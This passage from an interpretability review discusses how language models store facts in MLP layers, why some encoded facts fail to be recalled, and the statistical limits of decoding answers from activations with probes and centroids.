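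The second post in Google DeepMind's series gives a more detailed account than tracing had. According to the post, the first two attention layers gather the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a state from which one can read the athlete's sport, and later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The team tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. First they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier calculated from the weights of one attention head and the output vectors of the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then also removed the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. The remaining circuit reached up to 94% accuracy, or 85% if the lookup stopped after layer 6, compared with 33% for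 guessing. So the model looks up the sport while processing the name, before any text indicates what the prompt will ask.

This is better evidence about storage than a decoded vector alone. An athlete's sport is hard to guess from their name, and little in the circuit besides five MLP layers could supply it. But the team could not explain how the weights of those layers turn a name into a sport.

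The researchers' simplest hypothesis was that some neurons detect a name in one step. A neuron could receive 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtract 1.5, and pass on only positive results. It would then respond to the full name but not to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan, and its output could contain all the model's information about Michael Jordan. Each name might use a combination of such neurons rather than one. If this were right, the same neurons should matter for all facts about him. The researchers replaced the activation of one neuron at a time, measured how this affected several facts, and found little correlation between the effects. The MLP layers also depended on each other's outputs, so the lookup does not happen in one step.

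In a more complicated hypothesis, early MLP layers would turn every name into a nearly unique code, and later ones would look up the sport for that code. The coding step would keep the model from concluding that Michael Duncan plays basketball because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan do. As this hypothesis predicts, the state for a full name differed considerably from a combination of the states for its parts. But the sport should not be readable from a meaningless code, and a classifier could read it with increasing accuracy throughout the supposed coding layers. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones from the start. Nanda and colleagues rejected the strict version of the hypothesis but thought a looser version might be partly true.

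They did find one neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players and passed its output to the head that extracts the sport. On other text, it often responded to sports in general, and sometimes to unrelated things.

They explain the failure by arguing that memorised facts have no structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help with George Brett, who played baseball, so training doesn't push the model to arrange the two facts neatly. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to understand, even though the team controlled all the data. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative", though he still considers the circuit analysis among the most trustworthy studies of recall.

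The team recommends treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors it returns. This sensible approach treats fact vectors as the table's output, so one can study them in detail without learning how the weights hold the fact.

### What individual neurons add

By late 2026, several groups had become more optimistic about reading MLP layers neuron by neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders do. With a gradient-based tracing method, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the state a city is in.

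Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied facts directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. They examined neurons' output vectors, whereas researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that make it fire. A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors as words, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer.

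For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have almost nothing in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

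Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and several paths through the network contribute to the answer. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

This makes recall less mysterious than it seemed in 2023, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a name to a sport, which Nanda and colleagues tried and failed to work out. Shone and Dunlap mainly show what neurons contribute once they fire. The John neuron is part of the model's weights, and its output vector has a clear meaning, but it contains neither the fact about the program nor the one about the Gospel. Something else has to make it fire in each case. Similarly, the neurons that add "Argentina" or "Buenos Aires" in answer to a question about Ponce could do the same for every other Argentine.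 A readable vector in the weights can therefore be an answer vector too, and the link to Ponce lies in whatever determines which neurons fire.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. He thinks that neurons mostly group related things, and that their meanings branch out during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimates for Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

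Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the estimates preliminary. Nanda objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that some of its examples still seem to mix meanings. Nanda also doubts that anyone can ever guarantee a complete description of what a neuron does, since it may have other effects in combination with other neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata led at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. A fairer comparison is with a newer result on the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons. The newer result used better tools and possibly a different standard.

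*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, adds tests of whether descriptions can predict when a neuron fires. It also describes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. Even if nearly every neuron had a single function, that function would rarely be to store one fact. A neuron for Colorado would presumably help with questions about Denver, the Rocky Mountains and thousands of other subjects, so one could not edit a fact about any of them by changing that neuron alone.

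### Writing facts into an MLP by formula

Another way to study storage is to build a network that is known to contain a set of facts. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues give a formula for doing this without training. They represent each fact as a pair of vectors, such as a key for France and a value for Paris. An MLP stores the facts if, for every key, its output has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other. A language model also chooses its next token by comparing dot products.

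A Hebbian memory, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is an old way to store pairs in a matrix. It multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results. When it receives a key, it returns a sum of all the values, each weighted by how similar its own key is to the one received. Garcia and colleagues build the same kind of memory out of an MLP. Its first half turns an input *x* into $\phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx)$, where *A* and *G* are matrices of random numbers and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Its second half multiplies the result by a matrix that contains the facts:

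$$B = \frac{v_{f(1)}\,\phi(k_1)^\top + \dots + v_{f(F)}\,\phi(k_F)^\top}{F}$$

*F* is the number of facts, and $v_{f(i)}$ is the value that belongs to key $k_i$. For a query *q*, the output is therefore

$$B\,\phi(q) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \big(\phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q)\big)\,v_{f(i)}$$

The random matrices make unrelated keys interfere less. If their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the similarity between φ(*k*) and φ(*q*) is, on average, proportional to the square of the dot product of *k* and *q*. In a small example, the keys are (1, 0) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for Ecuador, and the values are (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Quito. When queried with France, an ordinary Hebbian memory returns (1, 0.6), because the keys have a dot product of 0.6. The MLP returns about (1, 0.36), apart from its overall scale. Both results favour Paris, but interference from other keys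 adds up in a memory with thousands of facts, so reducing it allows the same matrix to hold more facts.

The main result concerns capacity. If the keys and values point evenly in all directions, the number of parameters the MLP needs is

$$\text{parameters} = \Theta(F \log F)$$

which means that it grows in proportion to *F* log *F*. No method can improve on this rate as long as each parameter holds a fixed amount of information. There are $F^F$ ways to assign one of *F* values to each of *F* keys, so specifying one assignment takes $F\log_2 F$ bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts and 20 million for a million facts. The vectors in real language models don't point evenly in all directions. For them, the rate stays the same, but the MLP needs more parameters, by a factor that depends on the arrangement of the vectors.

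The memory also works inside a transformer block, where attention supplies only an approximate key. Garcia and colleagues show that the block retrieves the right value as long as the error in the key stays below about $\sqrt{d/(F\log F)}$, where *d* is the dimension of the vectors and *F* is the number of facts. Storing ten times as many facts at the same *d* therefore reduces the permitted error to less than a third of its previous value.

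This proves that an MLP can store facts at the best possible rate in a way that researchers fully understand, and it makes the key-value account more plausible. It doesn't show that trained models store facts this way. Many different sets of weights can give the same answers to the same keys, so finding one that works is weak evidence of which one training finds. Garcia and colleagues' comparison suggests that training finds a different one. Their basic MLP came within a factor of 6 to 10 of the capacity of MLPs trained by gradient descent, so the trained MLPs used their parameters more efficiently. A version that fits the output matrix to the particular facts came within a factor of 3 inside a transformer block.

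The evidence from trained models doesn't fit the construction closely either. The formula completes a lookup in one layer, while the lookup of a sport in Pythia took five layers that depended on one another. In the toy transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues, training stored the facts in the subjects' token vectors, and the MLP only selected among them. Garcia and colleagues list how pretrained models store facts as future work. To study this with their theory, researchers would have to identify the keys and values in a real model and check whether its weights are close to the sum the formula gives. Fact vectors could provide candidates for the values, but the keys would have to come from the MLP layers' inputs at the subject.

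## Facts a model holds but does not say

A fact in a model's weights doesn't always reach its answers. If a model replies "Chile" when asked for Aníbal Ponce's country, it may never have learned that he was Argentine. It may also have learned this and failed somewhere on the way to the reply. Four cases leave different traces:

| Case | What happens in the model | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
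| Never learned | Nothing in the weights links Ponce to Argentina | No wording of the question, and no method of reading the states, gives "Argentina" more often than guessing |
| Not retrieved | The weights contain the link, but this question doesn't activate it | Another wording gives "Argentina", while the states behind the wrong answer hold no trace of it |
| Outcompeted | "Argentina" reaches the intermediate states, but "Chile" scores higher at the output | "Argentina" is readable in the states behind the wrong answer |
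| Withheld | The model has settled on "Argentina" but writes something else because of its instructions or training | "Argentina" is readable in the states, and the model writes it once the reason to withhold it is gone |

When a model answers wrongly, the correct fact can be read from its activations only if the model retrieved the fact but then withheld it or produced a competing answer. If the model never retrieved the fact, it won't appear in the activations, even though the weights contain it.

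### Facts that only some questions retrieve

The largest study of failed retrieval, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of such models, so the researchers used only the model's answers to infer whether it had "encoded" a fact. The model read the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name or date, then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. Each task ran eight times. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right. To count as known, it had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage, two asking for the object and two for the subject.

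GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without first reasoning step by step. A version of the paper quoted by Search Engine Journal puts the share they could not recall at 26% to 34% without this reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. That version also attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall.

Part of this gap may come from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for recall. Suppose that it has a 90% chance of passing any test, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. Then

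$$\text{encoded} = 1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%, \qquad \text{recalled} = 0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

and a third of the facts look stored but inaccessible, although this model finds recall no harder than completing the passage. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, which makes the real effect smaller, but the two percentages still aren't directly comparable.

The comparison between directions is better evidence of failed recall. For example, Wikipedia states that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig there. Models answered reverse questions less well than direct ones, but did no worse on them when choosing from a list of options, so they could recognise some answers that they failed to produce. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts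 that a model couldn't recall without it, though the model may have inferred some of these from other facts.

None of this shows what the states contain when recall fails. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* gives more direct evidence, because the researchers taught the models the facts and could then change the models' states. They worked mostly with Pythia-410M, a small model, and with invented capitals. They first trained one copy of the model on 1,000 capitals written only as statements, and another on the same capitals in five forms, including questions, dialogues and commands. They then trained both copies on identical statements of 1,000 new capitals. The table gives the share of these new capitals that each copy produced.

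| Prompt | Practised statements only | Practised five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first of these prompts appeared in training. As far as the researchers could measure, the two copies had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference comes from practice before the new facts were introduced. This practice didn't have to involve capitals, since accuracy on the second and third prompts averaged 94.4% after earlier training on currencies. Even after training that paired countries with the wrong capitals, it was 68.1%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new statements still left its accuracy on the third prompt at zero.

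The researchers then changed the state at the last position, just before the answer. When they replaced the state from "- Capital of X:" with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

The inserted state did not need to come from a prompt about the same country. At layer 4, a state from another country's prompt gave 95.1%, and one from a prompt about currencies gave 94.6%. The part of the state that restores the answer therefore helps later layers retrieve the capital but does not contain it, so nobody could have read the capital from that part. Much of the effect at this layer comes from the prompt's last token, since rewriting the request to end in "is" gave 94.8% on its own. By layer 6, though, a state from a prompt without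 a country restored only 2%, compared with 70% to 78% for states from prompts that named one.

The same kind of change also works during learning. The researchers shifted the state towards that of another request form while the model learned from ordinary statements, then tested the model without intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 10.0% when the shift was random and 2.4% when there was no shift.

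Given these results, one failed prompt is poor evidence that a model never learned a fact. It is less clear how often wording alone blocks retrieval in larger models. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts without the special practice, probably because its original training had already included similar requests. According to Search Engine Journal, rephrasing a question made little difference in the frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested, but reversing the subject and object did make a difference.

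### Right answers that lose at the output

Finding outcompeted answers requires looking inside the run that went wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* does this for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions for each. The researchers tracked the first token of the right answer and counted a failure when another token containing a letter or digit scored higher at the output. They called a failure readable if the right token's best score between 40% and 90% of the way through the network beat the best scores of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

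| Method of reading the states | Readable failures |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Linear map to the final state, then the logit lens | 33% to 43% |
| Probe trained on right answers | 27% to 31% |
| Same probe trained on randomly chosen answers | 10% to 15% |

A random ranking of nine candidates would put the right one first about 11% of the time, so the first three methods clearly detect some information about the right answer. But all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so whether a particular answer counts as present depends heavily on the method used.

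The researchers then strengthened the right answer by setting the final state's component along that token's output vector to the median for the model's successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. But the intervention supplies the right answer, as Rana's moves between centroids do, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the model had retrieved it.

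The study supports this caution by comparing readable failures with unreadable ones in which the right token was about equally far behind. In all eight models, the intervention repaired the readable failures less often, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. If the intervention worked by releasing an answer the model already held, readable failures should have been easier to repair. Even with the first token right, only 31% to 38% of the failures ended in a correct full answer.

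The most informative experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The researchers took the state entering the last quarter of the network in the successful run and inserted it into the failing one. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The state at this depth therefore carries information specific to the fact, unlike the early states that helped Pythia retrieve other countries' capitals. That information may simply be the answer, which the successful run had already retrieved. The sample is also small, with 18 to 45 pairs per model.

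Rivals may win partly because they are common words. The model's average final state favoured the rival in 67% to 82% of failures, and how strongly it favoured a word correlated with that word's frequency. But removing the direction associated with frequency fixed at most 5.4% of failures.

An earlier version of the study mistakenly normalised the final state twice and reported that strengthening the right answer almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B. In the corrected experiments, which also used new prompts, strengthening it helped 90.7% of the time.

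### Recognising an answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask a broader question, namely whether a model's states rank answers better than its outputs do. They define knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer, in which some scoring method puts the right one higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

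Under one definition, a model's knowledge is hidden if an internal score, which can use the model's states, ranks answers better than every external score, which uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens.

The researchers compared three external scores with one internal score. Two external scores measured how likely the model was to generate an answer, with and without a correction for length. The third measured how likely the model was to call an answer true when shown it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's state after it had read the question and answer. The researchers trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, using one right and one wrong answer to each.

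One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The right answer ranked above the wrong one in three pairs by Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer, in five by its probability of calling the answer true, and in all eight by the probe's score.

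Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe scored higher than every external method in all three models tested. Its relative advantage over the best external method averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always asking the model to judge an answer, and this accounts for Llama's small gap. A better prompt might narrow the gap for the other two models too. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through the model's internal states may be recallable in the right context.

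In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. How impressive this is depends on the number of wrong answers. For the Volvo question, the 1,000 samples produced only five different answers, four of them wrong, and a random ranking would put a single right answer above four wrong ones 20% of the time. Other questions probably produced many more. This caveat doesn't apply to the 40% gap, because all the methods ranked the same candidates.

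The probe also measures recognition rather than recall, because it reads a state that the model computed after the researchers had put "Volvo Buses" in its input. A high score therefore doesn't mean that "Volvo Buses" was in the model's states when it was trying to answer. The model may have failed to retrieve it, in which case decoding those states would not have found it either.

Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly when the right answer was not added to the samples. The answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. Adding the right answer to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

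### Recall, truth and the decoder's own knowledge

A probe can separate right from wrong answers without detecting truth. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe that classifies individual statements well, which is also what truth directions are built to do, may be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can register that an answer is unfamiliar without having learned the right one. Gekhman and colleagues' own measure reduces this problem by comparing answers to the same question, but familiarity could still help rank them.

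Cheang and colleagues (Findings of the ACL, 2026) argue that internal states reflect recall more than truth. If so, a probe should fail on falsehoods that a model recalls readily. For example, if the training text often called Ponce a Chilean, the model would recall "Chile" most strongly, and the probe would rate that answer as correct. Such a probe could still be useful for detecting uncertain guesses, but it could not correct the model's firmly learned errors.

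Training a decoder on correct answers adds another difficulty, because the labels contain knowledge that the model may lack. If 60 of 100 people with Spanish surnames in the training set are Argentine, 25 Chilean and 15 Peruvian, the decoder learns to return "Argentina" whenever it detects a Spanish surname. It will be right about Ponce and roughly 60% of similar people in the test set, but the link from Spanish surnames to Argentina is in the decoder's weights, which learned it from the researchers' labels.

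Testing on new people doesn't remove the problem, since the same regularity holds for them. A decoder trained on random labels doesn't reveal it either, because random labels destroy the regularity that the real decoder can exploit. The probe in *On the Tip of the Tongue* found 14 to 21 percentage points more readable failures than its random-label version, but some of that difference could come from learning which answers are common. A decoder that receives only the text of the question, like Rana's control, tests this more directly. The logit lens avoids the problem because it isn't fitted to correct answers, though it has other biases.

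Rana found near misses, where the model answered wrongly but its state was close to the right country's centroid. These need the same caution, because a state that resembles those for neighbouring countries may be close to the right centroid without containing the fact.

### Facts a model uses but leaves out

A model can also retrieve a fact, use it and leave it out of its answer because the prompt asks only for the result. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) looked for such facts in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open models with 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters. A typical question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The model had to reply with just the number, and filler, such as a row of dots, separated the question from the answer.

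The filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on sums with one recalled fact, and Kimi K2's from 27% to 36% on sums with two. To find out what the models computed while processing the dots, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network. They subtracted each token's average probability across examples, which removes tokens that are always prominent, then added up the remainders and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw this list but not the question, and guessed which numbers the first model had been using.

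On questions the models answered correctly, the two highest-ranked numbers in the list were the two atomic numbers in 35% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 74% for Kimi K2. With the judge's help, these figures rose to 82% and 90%.

As a control, the researchers gave the judge the token list from a different question of the same type. In one DeepSeek V3 condition, the judge's accuracy on pairs of atomic numbers fell from 82.4% to 0%. The lists therefore carry information about the particular question, and the judge was not just guessing from the type of task.

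The control doesn't show how much of the answer comes from the list and how much from the judge. In another test, the researchers replaced both atomic numbers in the list with random numbers, and the judge still named both correctly in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2. This was possible because the lists also contained names and fragments of names. If "boron" is on the list, a judge that has learned the periodic table can supply its atomic number, 5. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among candidates in the list rather than generating them, but that conclusion is too strong given these figures. The accuracy without a judge is the safer measure of whether the numbers themselves were readable.

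Interventions confirm that the models use what they compute over the dots. When the researchers copied the stored attention data for 100 dots from one question into another, the first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. On sums of two facts, copying the 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53.

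The readings also help to explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, both numbers still appeared in its states, but their sum did not. The model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them, which nobody could tell from the wrong answer alone. In this case, reading activations does reveal knowledge that the answer omits, though only modest knowledge, since the model could presumably give the atomic number of carbon if asked.

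This is the closest any of these studies comes to withheld facts, but the models left the numbers out only because of instructions in the prompt. Brauer and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks in which the model has no reason to hide anything. A model trained to conceal a fact might represent it in directions that the unembedding doesn't map to words, in which case their method would miss it.

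## Where fact vectors and centroid decoding fail

Decoding a fact from a model's activations can fail even when the model has recalled the fact and isn't concealing it. The right answer may be missing from the candidate list, or too many answers may lie close together. The centroids may come from too few questions, and some answers span several tokens or can't be represented by a single point. A decoder can also return the right answer when the model hasn't recalled the fact, which is harder to notice because the score is still high.

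### Answers missing from the list

Centroid decoding always returns a name from its candidate list, even when the correct answer is not on the list. In the graph-paper example, the Argentine average is (5, 2) and the Chilean average is (2, 5). Suppose a question about a Peruvian produces the point (2, 1) and the list contains only Argentina and Chile. The decoder returns "Argentina" because the point is 3.2 from the Argentine average and 4.0 from the Chilean one.

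Rana's scores leave out such cases. A decoder without a rejection rule would also return a definite answer for the unclear replies he set aside, which made up 0.2% to 8.7% of replies, depending on the model.

Rejection rules come from research on open-set recognition, which studies how classifiers handle inputs from classes absent from their training data. *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection* (2024) sets each class's limit at the 99th percentile of distances to the class average and treats anything farther away as unknown. The three Argentine questions in the example lie at most 1.4 from their average, so a limit of 2 would accept them and correctly reject the question about the Peruvian. But if a question about a Uruguayan lands at (6, 1), it is also 1.4 from the Argentine average, and the rule accepts it as Argentine.

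*Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) instead divides the distance to the nearest centroid by the average distance to the others. This penalises states in the open space between centroids, which the paper describes as the riskiest region. The Peruvian's ratio is a suspiciously high 0.79, but the Uruguayan's is 0.25, lower than the 0.32 of the real Argentine question at (4, 1), so this rule assigns even more confidence to the wrong answer. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe the same failure in image recognition. Their remedy checks whether the predicted class has enough evidence of its own to accept the input, and it substantially reduced confident false acceptances on three image benchmarks.

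The problem is that researchers set the limit using only known classes, as *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out. With a limit at the 99th percentile, the decoder wrongly rejects about 1% of states whose answer is on the list, but choosing that percentile doesn't control how many states with an unlisted answer it accepts.

That number can be very high when there are many dimensions. Suppose states scatter around their centroid with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 128 dimensions. Their squared distance from the centroid averages 128, and a limit of about 168 accepts 99% of them. If the states for an unlisted country are centred 4 standard deviations from Argentina's centroid, their squared distance from that centroid averages 128 + 4² = 144, and the limit accepts about 90% of them as Argentine. Even at 8 standard deviations, it accepts about 15%, because most of the distance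 comes from scatter unrelated to the answer. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to all the class averages, because an input from a known class tends to have one distance well below the rest. Comparing distances cancels much of the common scatter, though it wouldn't help with the Uruguayan.

Researchers can measure this kind of error by removing one answer at a time from the list, giving the decoder the states for that answer, and counting how many it accepts. Neighbouring countries would probably be the hardest cases.

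### How far apart the centroids must be

Even if the right answer is on the list, a state can land nearer to a rival. Take two answers with the same spread in every direction and centroids *d* spreads apart. Only the position along the line between the centroids matters, and the decoder errs when a state strays past the midpoint, *d*/2 from its own centroid. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, this happens with probability

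$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With more candidates, adding up the chance of error for each rival gives an upper bound. In the table, every rival is *d* spreads away.

| Distance *d* | Two answers | 24 answers, at most | 10,000 answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | no useful bound | no useful bound |
| 4 | 2.3% | 52% | no useful bound |
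| 6 | 0.13% | 3% | no useful bound |
| 9.5 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 1% |

The bound is too high when a state can be closer to several rival centroids than to the correct one, because it counts that state once for each of those rivals. If 24 centroids are all 4 spreads from one another, the actual error is about 21%, which is still nine times the error for two centroids at the same distance.

Keeping the bound at 1% requires centroids about 6.7 spreads apart for 24 answers and 9.5 for 10,000. The required distance grows slowly, but a longer list also tends to include centroids that are closer together. A list of 10,000 cities contains many pairs in the same region with similar names and histories, and the closest pairs cause most of the errors.

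Measurements of weekday names give a realistic value for *d*. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) recorded Llama-3.1-8B's states at the last word of about 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday. In the two dimensions that best show the weekdays, the seven centroids form a ring. Neighbouring centroids are 0.90 ring radii apart, and states are typically 0.65 radii from their own centroid. If the scatter is equal in both dimensions, the spread in each is 0.65/√2 = 0.46 radii, so *d* is 0.90/0.46, or about 2, and the error for each pair of neighbours is about 16%.

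Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven weekdays together. Gupta and colleagues removed the shift by putting each weekday into the same excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven states. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, which raises *d* to about 5.5 and lowers the error to 0.3%. For Ponce, one could put many other names into the same question and subtract their average state. A decoder that uses more than two dimensions may separate the weekdays better even without the subtraction, so these figures show the effect of context rather than the best possible accuracy.

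The obvious test is to repeat the scoring with longer lists. It would be easy to make Rana's decoder choose among all 62 answers, not just those of the right kind. Adding several thousand cities would show whether the method could work outside a small set.

### Centroids built from too few questions

The error rates so far assume that the centroids are exactly right. In practice, each is an average of a limited number of states. If *n* independent states have unit spread in each of *p* dimensions, every coordinate of their average has a variance of 1/*n*. For five states in the 128 dimensions that Rana kept, the expected squared error of the centroid $\hat c$ is

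$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat c - c\rVert^2 = \frac{p}{n} = \frac{128}{5} = 25.6$$

which corresponds to a length of about 5. The centroid is therefore typically farther from its true position than two answers 4 spreads apart are from each other.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the error points in directions that don't separate the answers. But new states vary along those directions too, and this adds noise to every comparison. If both centroids come from *n* states, the error rate for two answers becomes approximately

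$$P(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sqrt{d^2 + 2p/n}}\right)$$

At *d* = 4, the error rate rises from 2.3% with perfect centroids to about 4% when each centroid is estimated from 50 states, and to about 17% when it is estimated from five.

The decoder does even worse on rare answers when the competing answers are common. Suppose that Argentina's centroid comes from 5 states, Chile's comes from 50, and their true centres are 4 spreads apart. The expected squared distance from a new Argentine state is 128 + 25.6 = 153.6 to Argentina's centroid and 128 + 16 + 2.6 = 146.6 to Chile's. The decoder would label most Argentine states "Chile" because its estimate of Chile's centre is more accurate. Subtracting *p*/*n* from each squared distance corrects this bias but doesn't remove the noise.

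The five questions behind one of Rana's centroids can come from only three subjects, and they may then give little more information than three independent questions. This would raise the squared error to about 43. But the spread within one answer is usually less than 1 after his whitening, and his high readability scores suggest that most questions aren't badly affected. An average over all questions could still hide poor results for the rarest answers.

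For an answer that hardly anyone shares, such as the name of Ponce's mother, a researcher could only average rewordings of questions about the same family, so the centroid would represent the family as well as the answer. For less extreme cases, researchers can build centroids from 3, 5, 10 and 20 subjects and check whether accuracy is still rising. They should also report scores separately for answers with few training subjects.

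### Answers of several tokens

Methods that score single tokens can identify at most one token of a name that spans several. If the logit lens returns "New", the answer could be New Zealand or New York. Centroid decoding returns the whole name because the researcher attached it to the centroid, but the hidden state may contain no more than the first token.

*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) tested how much of a name a single state contains. Its method, the Entity Lens (unrelated to the "entity lens" of Rohweder and colleagues), takes the state at a name's last token and inserts it at the model's input. A learned vector follows the state and prompts the model to write out the name. Each layer has its own learned vector, and the model's weights stay the same.

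Without seeing the original text, the best models wrote exactly the right name up to 65% of the time on names from news articles, 87% of which had at least two tokens. When Morand and colleagues also supplied the text, so that the model could copy the name from it, accuracy reached 93% for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. The last token's state therefore often contains only part of the name, and the model relies on earlier positions for the rest. How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens, so the state at "Ponce" probably identifies him less completely than the state at the end of a famous name.

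These figures understate what the states contain, because writing "New York City" for "NYC" counted as a failure and many wrong outputs were close in meaning. In a control that used random three-token sequences in place of names, Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them, so the method doesn't simply recover whatever tokens came before.

Averaging the states over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover, although it sometimes lost their order, so that "ITALY" came out as "YALIT". But a linear map from landmarks to their countries worked less well on the averaged states than on the last token's state. So the vector that best identifies a subject is not necessarily the best one for reading facts about it.

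The Entity Lens is only a partial remedy, because it writes out whichever name the state represents and doesn't select a relation. But it suggests a good test for any decoder of longer answers, which is to require the complete name, withhold the original text and compare the score with the score for random token sequences.

### Dates and quantities

Years and amounts, unlike separate categories such as countries, have an order, and their states can lie along a curve. Suppose the state for 1950 is (5, 0), the state for 1990 is (0, 5), and the years between lie on the quarter-circle joining them. The state for 1970 is about (3.5, 3.5), but the average of 1950 and 1990 is (2.5, 2.5), which is not the state for any year. A centroid for a long period can fall off the curve in the same way, and so can a state moved in a straight line from one year's state toward another's.

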